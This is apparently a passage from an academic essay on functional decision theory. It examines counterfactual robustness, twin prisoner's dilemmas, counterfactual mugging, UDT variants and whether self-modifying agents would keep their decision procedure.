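Staying is better only if r is above 0.999. Below that, whichever of staying and fleeing δ outputs, the other looks better. This is the same instability that FDT's proponents criticize in CDT.

In another of Soares and Levinstein's cases, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 to her, because she gets to talk to the gods, and surviving there is worth −$1. Escaping Death in either city is worth $1,000. A follower of CDT never climbs, because wherever Death is, she could do better in one of the cities, but FDT recommends climbing. If Death has a copy of δ and δ outputs climbing, the agent expects (1 − r) × $1,000 from going to a city instead, so climbing is better if r is above 1/2.

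| Situation in which the other party has its own copy of δ | FDT's verdict | Required r |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | Take one box | Above 0.00102 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, dollars | Cooperate | Above 0.001 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, utilities | Cooperate | Above 0.5 |
| Death on Olympus | Climb | Above 0.5 |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Above 0.999 |

An imperfect copy raises the threshold for r. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who matches the agent's move only 80% of the time. If this opponent works from its own copy of δ, and δ outputs cooperation, cooperating is worth 1.6 to the agent. Defecting is worth 1.4 if she would still be running δ and 2.6 if not, so cooperating is better only if r is above 5/6.

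FDT's verdicts can therefore hold with far less certainty than Counterfactual Robustness demands, and how much less depends on the stakes. The principle is most useful where a small loss decides between two bad outcomes, as in Damascus. None of these thresholds applies if the predictor examined the agent herself, because the forecast would have been based on whatever program she had. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein that may be common in practice, an artificial agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If they cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the agent and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The agent can calculate both figures by supposing that its programmers had given it a different program.

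### Why the twins are alike

It may be wrong to assume that the twin would have kept its program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* distinguishes agents that resemble each other because they share a creation process, as several AIs built from one base model do, from agents that independently develop similar solutions to similar tasks.

Two robots from the same factory load their programs from one file. If one robot had been running a different program, the most likely reason is that the file was different, in which case its twin would have been running that program too. Let k be the probability that the twin's program would have changed in the same way, given that the robot's program changed. The twin's choice then follows the robot's with probability r + (1 − r) × k, which replaces r in the thresholds. If k is 0.9, the robot cooperates in both versions of the dilemma even when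 r is 0.

For robots whose makers never met, k may be close to 0. Yudkowsky and Soares want these robots to cooperate too, since in their theory a human calculator and an alien one depend on the same function. The de dicto reading therefore works for sibling robots but not for unrelated ones that happen to think alike.

Tracing a program back to its origin also creates a difficulty in the smoking problem. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by changing how they decide. If a smoker asks what could have made her algorithm output "abstain", a natural answer is not having the lesion. She would then have been less likely to get cancer, so she abstains, as EDT recommends. To keep FDT's verdict that she should smoke, she has to imagine her algorithm changing while the lesion stays the same, even though the robot had to imagine the factory's file changing along with its program.

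Kocurek defends smoking by arguing that the agent's algorithm does not cause the lesion, but the robot's program does not cause the factory's file either. A defender could reply that the file contains the same function as the robot, whereas the lesion computes nothing. This distinction seems right, but FDT's proponents draw the same one with subjunctive dependence. An agent who drops Counterfactual Robustness avoids impossible outputs, but she still has to decide which things vary together.

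### How FDT's graphs hold the program fixed

In Soares and Levinstein's graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent sets a node for the output of FDT, and arrows run from it to her act and to the prediction. The graph has no node for which program she runs. Her act follows FDT's output in every situation she imagines, so she is still running FDT when its output changes. This is the de re half of Counterfactual Robustness. The graph also has no other function that could produce her act, so her algorithm can output two-boxing only if FDT does. This is the de dicto half. By leaving out a variable for her program, the modeller assumes the whole principle without giving any argument about what the agent would have been running.

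An engineer who wanted to drop the principle could add a node for the installed program and make the act follow whatever that program outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares do something close to this when they discuss a smoker who may be running either of two functions. The engineer would draw an arrow to the forecast from the installed program if the predictor examined the robot, or from the output of δ if the predictor downloaded a copy. The robot could then set the installed program to one that two-boxes without changing what any function outputs.

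The missing node also explains why, as Kocurek noticed, FDT's advocates often discuss what FDT recommends rather than what the agent's algorithm recommends. This suggests that they are thinking of agents who know they run FDT. For other agents, the two recommendations can differ. For example, a woman who decides by habit might face a predictor who has studied her habits. If she supposes that FDT outputs one-boxing, the forecast stays the same, because neither she nor the predictor's model runs FDT, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000. If she supposes instead that her own algorithm outputs one-boxing, the forecast changes too, and one-boxing looks better. She has to read the formula as referring to her own algorithm to get the advice that FDT's proponents would want to give her.

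Kocurek sums up FDT as "be the kind of agent it would be best to be." Soares and Levinstein stress that an agent uses FDT only to choose which act to perform, though Kocurek's summary may sound like advice about which algorithm to have. The restriction to acts also holds on the de dicto reading, because an agent who supposes that she had a different program has not installed one.

### Choosing a plan before reading the code

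Instead of fixing the program or letting it vary, a designer can have the agent choose a policy for all the observations it might make, including the text of its program. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, though they use the simpler version in their paper. Taylor's proposal that an agent's code depends on its policy is a related approach.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use a problem called counterfactual mugging to explain the appeal of policies. Omega, a being who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays her $100 only if she would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent following CDT or EDT keeps the $10. An agent following UDT,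 the forerunner of FDT, pays because she evaluates her act by the probabilities she had at the start.

They study two versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 chooses the best act for the present observation only:

π*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π*(o) = a)

Here π* is the agent's policy, o the observation, u the utility, and E the expected value under the agent's initial probabilities. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once, which matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If UDT 1.0 assigns probability x to pressing green the other time, pressing green has an expected value of $10x and pressing red $5(1 − x), so it presses red whenever x is below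 1/3. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible plans and presses green both times.

These formulas condition on the agent's own policy. Demski and colleagues point out that "I do a" is neither a contradiction nor a tautology for an agent that does not know the details of its policy. But an agent that has read its code can work out those details. To keep using the formulas, it has to evaluate its acts as if it had not yet worked out those details.

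Demski had proposed a way to do this ten years earlier in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (abramdemski, 2015), which describes an agent, Sandy, who bets with Omega on digits of pi that neither of them can predict. Omega cannot enforce payment, so it offers a bet only if it predicts that Sandy would pay after losing. Suppose she stands to win $2 or lose $1, so that each bet is worth $0.50 to her beforehand. If she loses and Omega shows her a proof of the digit, she learns that winning was mathematically impossible. If she then drops that case from her calculation, she sees only a loss of $1 and refuses to pay. Omega predicts this and never offers her a bet.

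Demski's remedy is to treat discovering that something is inconsistent like any other observation. Sandy's policy specifies what she does if a proof shows that she lost, and she evaluates that policy with probabilities that still allow for either digit. An agent could treat its calculation of δ's output the same way. It would then give weight to impossible situations only because it once could not rule them out, so it would not need a separate rule for what to imagine after ruling them out.

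The drawback is that the agent has to rely on what it believed before it had thought much. Demski and colleagues call these initial probabilities "terrible" because they can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps it. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a biased coin several times as a demonstration, and on tails considers only what the agent would have done after the tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to make an agent that learns by calculating behave the same way, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent only thinks for longer.

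### Predicting one's own acts

An agent could also avoid supposing anything about its program by predicting its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this option. The agent considers many possible "universes", each describing its own behaviour and its environment. It updates their probabilities on its own acts as well as its observations. To evaluate an act, it conditions on performing that act, as EDT recommends. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, conditioning on cooperating favours universes in which agents of its kind cooperate, so the agent expects its twin to cooperate too.

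The paper presents this as a way to get behaviour like FDT's without counterfactuals about impossible outputs. The agent does not know which policy it runs, so as far as it knows, each act is possible. Acting is then like choosing which universe to live in.

The method requires what the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, meaning the agent gives every act some probability after every history. This is easy to arrange by including a universe in which everything happens at random, but that may not be enough for an agent that has read its code. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it and its twin both run a program that cooperates, and gives the remaining probability to a universe in which both act at random. If it conditions on defecting, it must be in the random universe, where its twin cooperates half the time. Defecting is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Cooperating is worth slightly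 less than 2, because the random universe lowers the average, so the agent defects. With the dollar payoffs, defecting is worth $501,000 and cooperating nearly $1,000,000, so it cooperates.

The agent's near-certainty about its program has no effect when it evaluates defecting, because defecting is evidence that it was wrong about the program. The paper discusses a related danger, that an agent may believe any departure from its present policy would be strong evidence of living in a universe with low rewards. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never finds out whether the belief is true. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response.

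| Design | How the agent evaluates an option | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the program | Supposes that δ outputs the option | Needs an account of impossible outputs |
| Let the program vary | Supposes that it ran a program that outputs the option | Loses twins that came to δ independently |
| Choose a policy in advance | Compares plans using its initial probabilities | Relies on beliefs it formed before thinking much |
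| Predict its own acts | Conditions on taking the option | Needs to be unsure what it will do |

### What an agent that can rewrite itself would keep

An agent that can read its source code may also be able to change it, and might not keep the design its makers chose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT does not. If a robot that follows CDT expects a predictor to examine it tomorrow, it can cause the predictor to fill the box by rewriting itself today as a one-boxer. CDT recommends this rewrite, but it also recommends two-boxing if the predictor has already left. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

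abramdemski turned this idea into a test for counterfactuals about logic. The correct notion, he argued, is the one that an agent would rewrite itself to have if it lacked it. Sandy would pass up profitable bets for as long as she dropped impossible cases from her calculation, so she would rewrite herself to keep them in. He calls the argument informal and raises an objection to it. To predict whether Sandy would pay, Omega must already have some notion of what she would do in a situation that may never arise, and might be forcing that notion on her. His answer is more general. If an agent's estimates of its plans change whenever it proves something new, its later choices will conflict with its earlier plans, and it has a reason to prevent this whoever it is betting with.

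*Understanding Trust* makes part of this idea precise. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, neither version of UDT strictly prefers to modify itself. For UDT 1.1, they need only assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. A world that punished an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python would be unfair. For UDT 1.0, they also have to rule out problems like the one with the two buttons, because an agent that expected such problems would want to become more like UDT 1.1.

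A further theorem about UDT 1.0 comes closer to describing an agent that has read its code. It assumes the agent is certain that its acts are the output of the UDT 1.0 rule, but not that it knows which acts the rule selects. So the agent can trust its later choices without being able to predict them. The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent estimates the value of its later choices as accurately as if it knew what they were. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

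This theorem requires the agent to be certain which rule it follows, but it does not require Counterfactual Robustness. The agent evaluates its acts by conditioning, so it stays certain of this while it considers any act to which it gives nonzero probability. Because the results rely on conditioning, they do not carry over directly to the 2017 version of FDT, which intervenes on a graph.

An agent that lets its program vary would sometimes rewrite itself. Suppose its makers will copy it tomorrow and have it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with copies of itself, the copy will inherit the change, and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. But if its opponent is a twin that already exists and came to the same program independently, the agent supposes that rewriting itself wouldn't change the twin, so it sees nothing to gain. An agent that fixes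 its program cooperates in both cases and has no reason to rewrite itself. The program a self-modifying agent ends up with therefore depends on its initial design and on when it gets the chance to rewrite itself.

Even when an agent would rewrite itself, it need not adopt Counterfactual Robustness. It wants a program that cooperates with copies, and a short rule to cooperate with them would be enough, without any suppositions about impossible outputs. Under the fairness assumption, two programs that always behave the same way are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer one that reasons as FDT does. Demski's test can support the verdicts that FDT's proponents want, but it can't show that an agent should reach them by holding its program fixed.
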